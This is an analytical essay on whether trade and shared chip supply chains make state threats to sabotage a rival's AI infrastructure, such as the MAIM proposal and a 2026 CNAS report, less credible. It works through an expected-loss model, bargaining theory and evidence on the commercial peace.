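# Economic interdependence as a restraint on attacking a rival's AI infrastructure

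## The threat to attack AI infrastructure and the economic objection to it

Economic interdependence means ties of trade, production and finance between two states that would seriously harm both if broken. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether such ties keep states from attacking each other, and since 2025 the question has also arisen about attacks on AI infrastructure. Some strategists predict or recommend threats to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres and chip supply if the rival comes close to an AI system powerful enough to dominate everyone else. They usually have in mind the United States and China, which trade heavily with each other and rely on the same supply chain for advanced chips. An attack could seriously damage the attacker's own economy, and a rival that recognises this may conclude that the attack will never come.

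AI infrastructure is the data centres, chips, chip factories and power supply that developers need to train and run advanced AI systems. In June 2026, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026) put that year's spending on it by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion. Spending on this scale makes the infrastructure worth attacking, but it also means that a conflict over it would harm investors, suppliers and customers in many countries, possibly including the attacker's.

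### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects that seek it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

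The reasoning starts from superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promises of peace. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, or the developer might lose control of the system. Either prospect gives other states a motive to wreck the project before it finishes, and a government that foresees this has a reason to hold back.

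A state that wants to disable a rival's AI infrastructure must first spy on the rival to learn what it is building. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists the steps beyond spying: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The MAIM proposal arranges these as an escalation ladder, so that a rival can back down after one of the milder steps. Here, "strike" means any deliberate attack that disables a rival's AI infrastructure, by any of these methods. The economic effects depend heavily on the method, because sabotage that nobody can trace need not interrupt trade, whereas bombing almost certainly would.

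Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons for thinking that such attacks would work. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. They also judge the supply chains for the best AI chips to be fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. They offer this last point as evidence that the threat is feasible, but it is also the basis for the economic objection. American and Chinese developers both depend on a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a state that blocks the chain may cut off its own supply too.

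Under MAIM, a state acts first, when it judges a rival's AI project to be an imminent danger, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. This difference bears on the economic cost. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, and add that the deterrent does not depend on identifying who carried out the sabotage. The Iranian comparison is weak evidence on the economic point, because the United States had traded very little with Iran for decades and so had few commercial ties to lose.

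It was unclear at first whether the proposal was a forecast or a recommendation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised the question in an early response, and Delaney later separated the two readings in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In that paper, the forecast has three steps. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence; China therefore acts to disable the American project; and the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. The economic objection disputes the second step, arguing that China would not act if it would lose too much by doing so. The same objection applies if the countries are reversed.

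### An American report on stopping China

For a year and a half the discussion stayed mostly among AI-safety researchers and a few defence analysts. Then, on August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes does not predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks what Washington and Beijing would do.

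The paper recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that the government open diplomatic channels with China on AI, track the inputs to AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

Press coverage focused on the military option. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also considers sabotage through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to a French news article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls bombing the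 most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

Stokes returned to the subject at an online event on September 3, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026). The article also carries a rebuke from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. It acknowledges that a think-tank report is not a US government decision. Attacks on data centres were no longer hypothetical, since Iran had hit Amazon facilities in the Gulf that March.

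### What makes a threat credible

A threat is credible if the target believes the threatener would carry it out, because doing so would serve the threatener when the time came. A country's threat to shoot back at an invading army is credible because, once the invasion starts, fighting is better for the country than surrendering. A threat is hollow if the target discounts it because carrying it out would do the threatener more harm than good, as when a shopkeeper threatens to burn down the whole street, including their own shop, over a small unpaid bill.

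MIRI divides a threat's credibility into capability (the technical means to act) and will (the resolve to act despite the costs to oneself). The economic objection is about will. On this view, the attacker could disable the data centres but probably would not choose to.

Lost trade would clearly fit among the costs in MIRI's definition, but the published critics of MAIM have mostly focused on other things. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in ways that weaken it. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual and offers no clear red line, meaning a threshold that would trigger a response. Outsiders may be unable to tell how far a project has got or who sabotaged it, and a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney doubt the threat's credibility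 mainly because of the risk of military escalation, and they leave trade out of their argument. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by attacking an American AI project, even with code, and its leaders might prefer to risk American dominance.

An earlier response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), came from the RAND Corporation within weeks of the proposal's publication. Hendrycks and Khoja quote and answer several of its points: that threatening sabotage is itself coercive, that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and that a rival has little reason to halt its programme if halting costs it about as much as being attacked. None of these points concerns trade, and the commentary's abstract does not mention it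 either. Later RAND essays propose substitutes for the threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt.

MIRI's essay comes closest to the economic question but says little about it. It concentrates on red lines that a rival cannot monitor and on sabotage that delays a project without stopping it. It mentions economic harm twice, first with sanctions as an example of punishment and then in describing what China might suffer for invading Taiwan. In both cases the harm falls on the country being punished. The essay says that open attacks would have diplomatic and escalatory consequences that call the attacker's will into question, but it does not include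 the attacker's lost trade among them.

The omission may be reasonable where an attack carries a high risk of nuclear war. Leaders unwilling to take that risk would not attack anyway, and lost exports would hardly deter those willing to take it. Where the nuclear risk is low, the economic loss could decide whether a government attacks. For example, it might expect an open but limited attack, such as one on the power supply of a single data centre, to stay well below the nuclear threshold but still end most trade with the victim.

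### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Assessments of how much lost trade would matter to a state usually start from a distinction in Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977), a founding work on interdependence. Sensitivity is the immediate shock when a tie breaks, before the state can change its policies. Vulnerability is the loss that remains after the state has had time to find substitutes.

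Oil is the standard example. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are hit equally hard when the price doubles, so they are equally sensitive. If one can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is much more vulnerable. If a chip factory closed, a week of panic buying would show sensitivity, and a shortage that persisted three years later because nobody else could make the part would show vulnerability.

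Vulnerability is a better guide than sensitivity to whether a threat is credible, because a government that fears permanent subjection will accept a year of economic losses to avoid it. Sensitivity still matters because leaders can lose office or their resolve during such a year. The two states may not be equally vulnerable, so one's threat to strike may be empty while the other's threat against the same kind of target, made at the same time, is credible.

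### The objection in five premises

The economic objection to threats like MAIM runs as follows.

1. A strike on a rival's AI infrastructure would break ties, or destroy goods, that the attacker needs.
2. The attacker's resulting loss would be large.
3. The loss would weigh on the leaders who decide whether to strike.
4. The loss would exceed the harm that the strike averts.
5. The rival knows this and discounts the threat.

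Together, the five premises imply that the threat is not credible, but the argument fails if any of them is false. Later sections test them against theories of trade and war, the chip supply chain, the trade disputes of 2025, market behaviour and the attacks of 2026.

The first premise looks strong if the attack is the bombing of a chip factory that supplies both sides, and weak if it is malware that slows one training run and leaves no signature. The second depends on vulnerability, because an enormous loss in the first month may shrink as firms find other suppliers. The third is easy to overlook, but a country's loss does not automatically hurt its leaders. Exporters, shareholders and shoppers bear most of it, and a leader may be well shielded from these groups or may even gain from a confrontation abroad.

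Most of the disagreement will be over the fourth premise, which compares two quantities that nobody has measured. Hendrycks and Khoja put the harm averted close to the maximum, since they expect sole possession of superintelligence to let a state dominate its rivals completely. CNAS puts it lower. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. The value of a strike also depends on how likely it is to succeed. A strike that lowered the chance of domination by ten percentage points would be worth a tenth of the harm that leaders think domination would do to them. If MIRI is right that sabotage mostly causes delay, a strike could be worth even less, although a short delay might be valuable to a state that was about to catch up.

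The fifth premise concerns what the rival believes, and here the objection may be overstated. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterrence can work without certainty, noting that no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. MIRI, despite its doubts, accepts that cautious leaders might give up a project if they thought the chance of sabotage was high enough, even if the expected gain favoured going ahead. A rival who thinks the attacker will probably hold back to avoid economic loss still has to decide what to do about the chance that it won't.

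## When economic loss decides whether a threat is believed

The fourth premise of the economic objection is that an attacker would lose more from a strike than it gained, and the fifth is that the rival knows this and discounts the threat. Both depend on how a government weighs an almost certain economic loss against a danger that may never arrive. A formula shows when the loss changes the decision.

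### The attacker's choice

A government that goes by expected losses will strike if

p·d·V > E + M

Here p is the chance that the rival's AI project, left alone, leads to the attacker's subordination, d is the share of that chance that a strike would remove, and V is the loss from subordination. Their product is the harm the attacker can expect to avert by striking. On the other side, E is the economic loss from striking, such as lost exports, missing components and lower investment. M is the expected military loss, which is the damage from retaliation or war multiplied by its probability.

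These numbers are illustrative, and losses are in percent of one year's GDP. V can exceed 100 because subordination would last many years. Suppose p is 0.2 and d is 0.3, so a strike lowers the chance of subordination from 20 percent to 14 percent. Suppose also that M is 2, which could stand for a 1 percent chance of a war that destroys two years' output, and that E is 9.

If the strike had no economic cost, it would be worth making whenever 0.06V exceeded 2, or V exceeded about 33. With the economic cost included, 0.06V has to exceed 11, so V has to exceed about 183. Economic loss therefore changes the decision only if V is between about 33 and 183.

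Fairly ordinary disagreements about the future can put a government on either side of the upper limit. Leaders who expected subordination to cost 3 percent of GDP a year for twenty years would put V at 60 (without discounting future losses), and the economic loss would deter them from striking. If they expected to lose 10 percent a year over the same period, V would be 200 and they would strike despite the loss. So the fourth premise may hold for one set of leaders and fail for their successors, even if trade between the two countries has not changed.

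### How much of the danger a strike removes

The value of d depends on how long a strike would delay the rival and on what the attacker could do with that time. A quantitative model from July 2026 gives a rough estimate of the delay. It starts from an existing forecast of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, estimates the American and Chinese shares, and assumes that more computing power also speeds up software improvements. It then removes part of one country's present or future capacity and calculates how much later that country would reach superintelligence.

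The delays were roughly one to five years, and no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. One reason is that each year's new capacity exceeds the previous year's, so a country that keeps building soon replaces what it lost. The victim can also concentrate the capacity that survives. When the author assumed that the government would give nine-tenths of it to the leading developer for research alone, most of the delay from even a large attack disappeared. After a smaller attack, the developer could have more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

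These estimates make the strong assumption that the victim keeps racing and spends whatever it takes to rebuild. The delay would be longer if investors and insurers abandoned data centres that had become targets, as they might, and the government did not replace their money. The result also depends heavily on how fast software improves once AI does most of the research, which nobody can yet measure over the relevant range. The model covers only physical destruction, so it can't be used to estimate the effects of cyberattacks or covert sabotage.

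Even a reliable estimate of the delay would not determine d. A state one year behind its rival might catch up during a two-year delay, and the strike would then have removed most of the danger. A state five years behind would probably face the same danger two years later. It could use the time to negotiate, but its attack would make agreement harder to reach. The model's author expects a victim to move its AI work to hardened sites under military control and, if it still won the race, to treat the attacker less generously.

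That last effect can cancel the benefit of striking. Suppose V is 250, so the strike averts an expected loss of 15 at a cost of 11. If the victim's hostility then raised the loss from subordination to 300, the attacker's expected loss would fall only from 50 (20 percent of 250) to 42 (14 percent of 300). The strike would avert a loss of 8, less than the 11 it cost.

Mazarr doubts that either country could do enough damage, arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a conventional attack has a small d, while a nuclear attack has an M so large that lost trade would hardly matter.

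### How much a rival's lead threatens

V is the most disputed quantity in the formula. Hendrycks and Khoja describe many traditional gaps in military strength as "costly but bearable", but they expect states to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their existence. They also argue that pursuing such dominance can count as an act of war. Leaders who agreed with them would put V far above 183.

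Such leaders might also refuse to measure national survival in GDP. If they thought subordination and nuclear war equally ruinous, they would ignore lost trade and compare only how much a strike lowers the chance of subordination (six percentage points in the example) with how much it raises the chance of nuclear war.

The political scientist James Fearon puts the danger much lower in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a state with nuclear weapons is extremely hard to conquer because it can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating the invader's army. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States and China, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

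To overcome this obstacle, a state with advanced AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. Fearon considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence. For a disarming strike to succeed, thousands of uncertain steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The rival could meanwhile add decoys, hide weapons and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival developing advanced AI first does not justify panic or very costly policies.

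On this view, V excludes conquest and consists of lost economic standing, weaker influence on lesser issues and perhaps the loss of marginal territory. These losses could still be large, but a government might reasonably weigh them against lost trade. Nuclear weapons then discourage a strike both by limiting what the attacker has to fear from its rival's success and by increasing what it has to fear from retaliation.

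Fearon's argument covers what a hostile government could do with superintelligence. He writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, and nuclear deterrence offers little protection against those. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a developer's allies to worry that it might lose control of its system. For a government with the same worry, V stays high whatever happens to nuclear deterrence. But that government would have to worry about its own AI project too, and striking a rival would not make that project safer.

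In the CNAS paper, Stokes argues that there are limits to each of several ways AGI could shift power, including faster growth, new military capabilities and influence over information. This contradicts Hendrycks and Khoja less than it seems to, because he is writing about AI at roughly human level and they are writing about superintelligence. People who accept both positions can still disagree about how quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, and that disagreement mainly affects p.

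A government acts on its own beliefs about these questions, whether or not they are correct. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes this point in another chapter of the RAND collection, citing Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation leading to disaster. He thinks Chinese leaders might come to feel similarly if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI. They might also be content to follow closely behind, believing China would be better at putting the technology to use, or they might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

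Trade may itself reduce V. Delaney points out that even an overwhelmingly powerful United States might leave China alone, partly because it would lose the gains from trade in a confrontation. This is only partly reassuring, because a country with superintelligence might be able to replace much of what it used to import, and China would have to rely on an American interest that could disappear just when the balance of power had shifted.

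States might also attack to protect a lead they already have. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war both to secure its advantages for themselves and to deny them to rivals. If a leading state attacked to preserve its monopoly, its independence might not be at stake. Its V would then be smaller than that of a state that feared subordination, so economic loss would be more likely to restrain it.

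### Weak evidence, covert sabotage and general war

The range of V in which economic loss matters changes greatly when the other quantities change. The table gives the original example and three variations. The last two columns show how large V must be before a strike is worthwhile, first without economic loss and then with it.

| Case | p | d | M | E | V needed with no economic loss | V needed with economic loss |
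|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 33 | 183 |
| Open strike on weak evidence | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 133 | 733 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 55 |
| Open strike likely to start a general war | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50 | 9 | 833 | 983 |

With weak evidence, the attacker sees only a 5 percent chance that the rival's project will lead to its own subordination. The economic loss is the same as before, but the expected benefit of a strike is a quarter as large, so the range in which trade prevents the attack is four times as wide. Economic ties are therefore most useful for preventing attacks based on suspicion.

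Such attacks are a real possibility if states can hide their progress. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) modelled a state considering a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. If its rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they cannot, the state may be tempted to invest in secret, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. An AI project only partly fits this pattern, because outsiders can see a large data centre but may not know what its owner is training there.

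Covert sabotage has a smaller E because the victim may not know whom to punish. If the victim has a 10 percent chance of identifying the attacker, as assumed in the table, the expected economic loss falls from 9 to 0.9 and the expected military loss from 2 to 0.2. Sabotage is also assumed to remove only a third as much of the danger as an open strike. Mueller describes a similar trade-off: threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, but attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less.

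If sabotage and an open strike are both available, economic loss affects which one a government chooses. With the numbers in the table, an open strike becomes the better option only when V exceeds about 248. If neither method had any economic cost, that threshold would be 45. When V is between 55 and 248, economic ties make the attacker choose sabotage over bombing, so the rival's AI infrastructure remains under threat. They prevent an attack altogether only when V is between 10 and 55.

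Secrecy reduces only the part of E that comes from the victim's response, such as sanctions or an export ban. Sabotaging a chip factory that supplies both countries would hurt the attacker even if nobody traced it. The victim might also cut trade on suspicion alone, in which case the chance of proof would be a poor guide to the economic cost.

In the case of a general war, the attacker puts the chance of a war that destroys two years' output at 25 percent instead of 1 percent, which raises M from 2 to 50. The attacker then needs a V of more than 833 even if it ignores trade, and counting the economic loss raises that requirement by less than a fifth. A government that expected such a war would also expect to lose the trade as part of it. Estimates of the cost of a war over Taiwan can combine war damage with lost trade, and adding such a figure to M would count some of the damage twice.

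The arithmetic supports Wildeford and Delaney's focus on escalation more strongly for an attack that would probably lead to war between nuclear powers than for a limited attack. In the example, M equals E when the chance of war is about 4.5 percent, and below that the economic loss is the larger deterrent.

### What the target stands to lose

The target's calculation differs from the attacker's because the target does not know how much the attacker values avoiding subordination, and because a strike would break trade ties that both sides need.

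Suppose the target thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the attacker's V is below 33, a 20 percent chance that it is between 33 and 183, and a 40 percent chance that it is higher. If the two countries did not trade, the target would put the chance of a strike at 60 percent. If they do trade, an attacker in the middle range holds back, and the chance falls to 40 percent. Interdependence has made the threat less credible, and to that extent the economic objection is right.

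But interdependence also increases the damage from a strike. If the target's loss rises from 10 to 18 percent of GDP, its expected loss rises from 6 percent (0.6 × 10) to 7.2 percent (0.4 × 18). A less credible threat can therefore deter more, provided the loss exceeds 15 percent. If trade raised the loss only to 12 percent, the expected loss would fall to 4.8 percent and the deterrent would be weaker.

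Which of these happens depends largely on which state needs the trade more. Relying heavily on a rival weakens a state's threat against it, because losing the trade would hurt the state and might not hurt the rival. If the rival is the more dependent one, the same trade may strengthen the threat.

Lost trade can also weaken the objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr that a rival loses about as much by halting a project as by being attacked. The objection holds if only the project is at stake. But if an attack would also end most of the trade between the two countries, the rival can keep that trade by halting, so being attacked is clearly worse.

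The threat is hollow only if the target thinks a strike very unlikely or the loss from it small. Delaney's estimates imply neither. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, and a 60 percent chance that it would then take action that set American AI development back by at least six months. Together these make a probability of about 42 percent. His reasons why China might hold back include the fear of escalation but not the loss of trade, so accounting for trade could lower the figure. It would have to fall a great deal before an American government could safely ignore the danger. Mueller notes that even a small chance of catastrophic loss tends to be taken seriously when the threat is nuclear.

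Still, a government may believe a threat and carry on anyway. An expected loss of 7.2 percent of GDP, though a strong reason to abandon a project of modest value, is a weak reason to give up superintelligence for a government that expects it to bring decades of rapid growth or prevent domination by someone else.

### The objection from bargaining theory

The formula ignores that governments that threaten each other usually also negotiate. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war brings losses to both sides, there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. A theory of war then has to explain what stops leaders from reaching it. One of his explanations is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to exaggerate, and greater losses from war do not remove that obstacle.

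Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, applies this reasoning to trade. He treats a crisis as a contest of resolve in which neither side can fully observe how determined the other is. The prospect of losing trade may make a state less willing to fight, but its opponent can see that it trades and may demand more, so the effect on the chance of war is uncertain.

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, illustrated the point with two states, A and B, that compete for $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the winner takes everything. Fighting would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, but only B knows its exact cost. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights.

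Gartzke and colleagues calculate that A will offer B $30. B would win $50 on average by fighting, before its costs, so it accepts if fighting would cost it $20 or more, which is true half the time. They then suppose that each state gains $10 from trade as long as peace lasts. A knows that B values the trade, so it offers only $20, and B accepts in the same cases as before. The gains from trade change the terms of the settlement without changing the chance of war.

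Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found an error in this calculation. Gartzke and colleagues had overlooked A's interest in avoiding war. Even without trade, A does better by offering $40, which gives it an expected $52.50, than by offering $30, which gives it $50. At $40, B fights only if its cost is below $10, so the chance of war is 25 percent. With trade, A also stands to lose $10 if war breaks out, and its best offer stays at $40. Together with the $10 from trade, this gives B at least as much as it could expect from fighting, whatever its costs, so the chance of war falls to zero.

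The correction is sound, and it rules out the claim that known economic losses have no effect on the chance of war. The size of the effect depends on the numbers used. If each state gained only $2 from trade, the chance of war would be 20 percent by the same method, down from 25. Trade can also change the terms. A's offer stays the same when both sides gain equally, but A reduces it by half of B's gain when only B gains. A state that has much more to lose than its rival therefore secures peace partly by accepting worse terms.

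Some evidence also suggests that raising the losses from war reduces conflict less than one might expect. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro studied military spending, which increases the losses an attacker would face, and found that even sharp increases in spending brought only modest gains in deterrence. Lost trade may work differently, because it harms both sides and involves no weapons. But their result is a reason to be cautious about treating the fall from 25 percent to zero as a forecast.

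In a dispute over AI, the threatening state might demand that its rival halt a project, or it might settle for a slower pace, inspections or shared access to the results. If the threatening state obviously depends on trade, the rival can hold out for one of the milder demands. A threat that would be too costly to carry out to force a complete halt may still be credible enough to obtain inspections.

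Gartzke and colleagues allow for one case in which losses alone keep the peace, when a state would lose more by fighting than the whole prize is worth and so prefers to concede. They think economic losses seldom reach that level except in minor disputes. Whether a race for superintelligence could qualify depends again on V. Trade losses would fall far short for leaders who share Hendrycks and Khoja's fears, because they see the prize as national survival, but might be large enough for leaders who share Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence.

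Fearon's 1995 article offers another explanation for war that is harder to fit into the $100 example. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to convince its rival that it won't exploit its strength later. The rival may then prefer to fight early, even if both know exactly how much they would lose in a war. Delaney considers whether the United States could reassure China by instructing its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government. He doubts that any such promise would bind a country that had become too powerful for others to pressure. The loss of trade makes fighting early less attractive, but it does not make the promise more believable.

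Gartzke and colleagues see economic ties differently, as a way to show resolve. In their model, B can end the trade before A makes its offer. A state that is ready to fight loses little by doing this, because it expects the war to end the trade anyway. A bluffing state would rather keep the trade and accept a poor settlement. Ending the trade can therefore convince A that B is willing to fight, and A then makes a better offer.

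They give two historical examples. During the Agadir crisis of 1911, a dispute over Morocco, France and Britain withdrew funds from German banks and set off a financial crisis in Germany, which later conceded the French claim. In November 1956, after British and French forces attacked Egypt to seize the Suez Canal, the United States sold pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. In both cases the damage fell mainly on the country under pressure, so the examples are better evidence for economic coercion than for the willingness to bear a loss. A government can also signal that willingness by persisting with a threat while its own country's share prices fall.

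A state that cut off trade before striking a rival's AI infrastructure would show resolve and also leave itself less to lose by attacking. If it had already absorbed 6 of the 9 percentage points of economic loss in the original example, only 3 would remain to discourage the strike, and the V needed to justify it would fall from about 183 to about 83. This holds only if trade would stay broken whatever the state did next. If its rival offered to restore trade in return for peace, the state would again have the full 9 points to lose by attacking.

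## The liberal view that trade and shared production restrain states

The worked example of an attacker's choice used an invented figure for lost trade, 9 percent of one year's GDP. The debate over whether real losses are that large, and whether such losses have ever kept states from fighting, is much older than the one about AI. The commercial peace is the thesis that trade and investment between states make war between them less likely. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade makes two nations dependent on each other. Later writers in the liberal tradition, which sees commerce and representative government as causes of peace, proposed several mechanisms for this effect, some of which apply much better than others to a strike on data centres.

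### How commerce could restrain a government

Norman Angell, a British journalist, made the best-known early case for this view in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that an industrial country's wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, which a conqueror cannot carry off and will probably destroy by trying. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the collapse of credit in London would also ruin German banks and merchants who did business there. The victor would lose more than it gained by confiscating property, and if it annexed the territory without confiscating anything, the property would stay with its old owners.

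Angell's book argued that a great European war would not pay, even for the winner. People often misremember it as declaring such a war impossible, a few years before one began. Angell wrote it because governments and voters still believed that war could pay and might go to war on that belief. The First World War therefore does little to discredit Angell's economics, but it is strong evidence that being right about the economics does not prevent a war. Angell defended the second premise of the economic objection, that the attacker's loss would be large. He feared that the loss would not weigh on the leaders who decide, in which case the third premise would fail.

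Richard Rosecrance's *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) compared two ways a state can seek wealth, taking territory or specialising and trading, and argued that after 1945 trading became much cheaper. Holding down a hostile population had grown expensive, while open markets gave Japan and West Germany the materials and customers that their wartime governments had tried to seize. This restrains a state that wants to be richer, but a state that fears domination by a rival with superintelligence wants safety, which it can't get through trade unless the rival is willing to sell access to the system itself.

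In *Producing Security* (2005), Stephen Brooks turned from trade to production, arguing that multinational companies had spread the making of advanced goods over so many countries that a conqueror of any one of them would capture only part of the production process. Foreign investors would leave, and parts and knowledge would stop arriving from abroad. Peter Liberman had found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers, above all Nazi Germany, extracted a great deal from modern industrial economies. Those economies made far more of what they needed at home than present-day ones do, so Liberman's cases do not settle whether Brooks is right about economies today. Brooks also expected the effect to be strongest among the great powers and much weaker among developing countries.

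Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) moved the emphasis to capital markets. Money can leave a country within hours, so a leader who threatens war can quickly drive investment out of an economy open to foreign capital. In data on pairs of states from 1950 to 1992, Gartzke found fewer disputes where governments placed fewer restrictions on capital and currency. After he controlled for these restrictions, economic development and similar foreign-policy interests, shared democracy no longer seemed to make disputes less likely. His explanation draws partly on his earlier model, with Li and Boehmer, of how states signal resolve.

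### The statistical record

In most tests of the commercial peace, each observation is a pair of countries in a given year, and the outcome is whether the two had a militarised interstate dispute, meaning that one threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. Very few of these disputes become wars.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett did the most to establish the liberal result. In 1997 they published an analysis of pairs of states from 1950 to 1985 that were neighbours or included a major power. They measured each country's trade with the other as a share of its GDP and used the lower of the two shares, reasoning that the less dependent state is freer to break the tie. Pairs that scored higher on this measure had fewer disputes, even after Oneal and Russett allowed for democracy, alliances and relative power. In 1999 they extended the data back to 1885 and reached the same conclusion.

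Katherine Barbieri had reported the opposite in 1996. She studied the years 1870 to 1938, measured each partner's share of a country's total trade, and found that extensive ties made disputes more likely. The choice of period and measure explains some of the disagreement. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig also point out in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008) that Barbieri did not control for distance. Countries close together trade more and quarrel more, so an analysis that ignores distance can make trade look dangerous when the real cause is proximity.

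A harder problem is that peace also promotes trade. Firms avoid building factories in a country that their own may soon be fighting, and hostile governments impose tariffs and embargoes on each other. If trade had no effect on the chance of war, researchers would still find that pairs of states with little trade fought more often, because their hostility had driven the trade away. This reverse causation makes trade seem to prevent more wars than it does.

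Conflict also reduces trade. Martin and colleagues estimated that trade between two countries falls by more than 35 percent when they have a dispute and takes about 17 years to recover fully. They also found that trade was already unusually low in the three years before the dispute. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to separate this effect from trade's effect on conflict by estimating both together, with one equation for each. They concluded that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that the conflict equation had not properly allowed for distance and the size of countries, and that trade reduced conflict once it did.

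Feng, Huang, Li and Meissner (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, looked for trade that had grown for reasons unrelated to politics. They used data for 1962 to 2014 and the spread of cheap air freight, which helped some pairs of countries far more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels 14,000 kilometres, but the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so they gained little. If trade grew faster between pairs like Lithuania and Iraq, the reason was geography, which makes it much easier to attribute a later fall in conflict to the trade.

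*How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article Meissner co-wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that doubling trade lowers the chance of a militarised dispute by roughly 30 percent. An annual risk of 4 percent, for example, would fall to 2.8 percent. Evidence from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, gave a similar result. Trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as strategic rivals. The largest reductions in risk were in East and Southeast Asia, and China was among the countries that benefited most.

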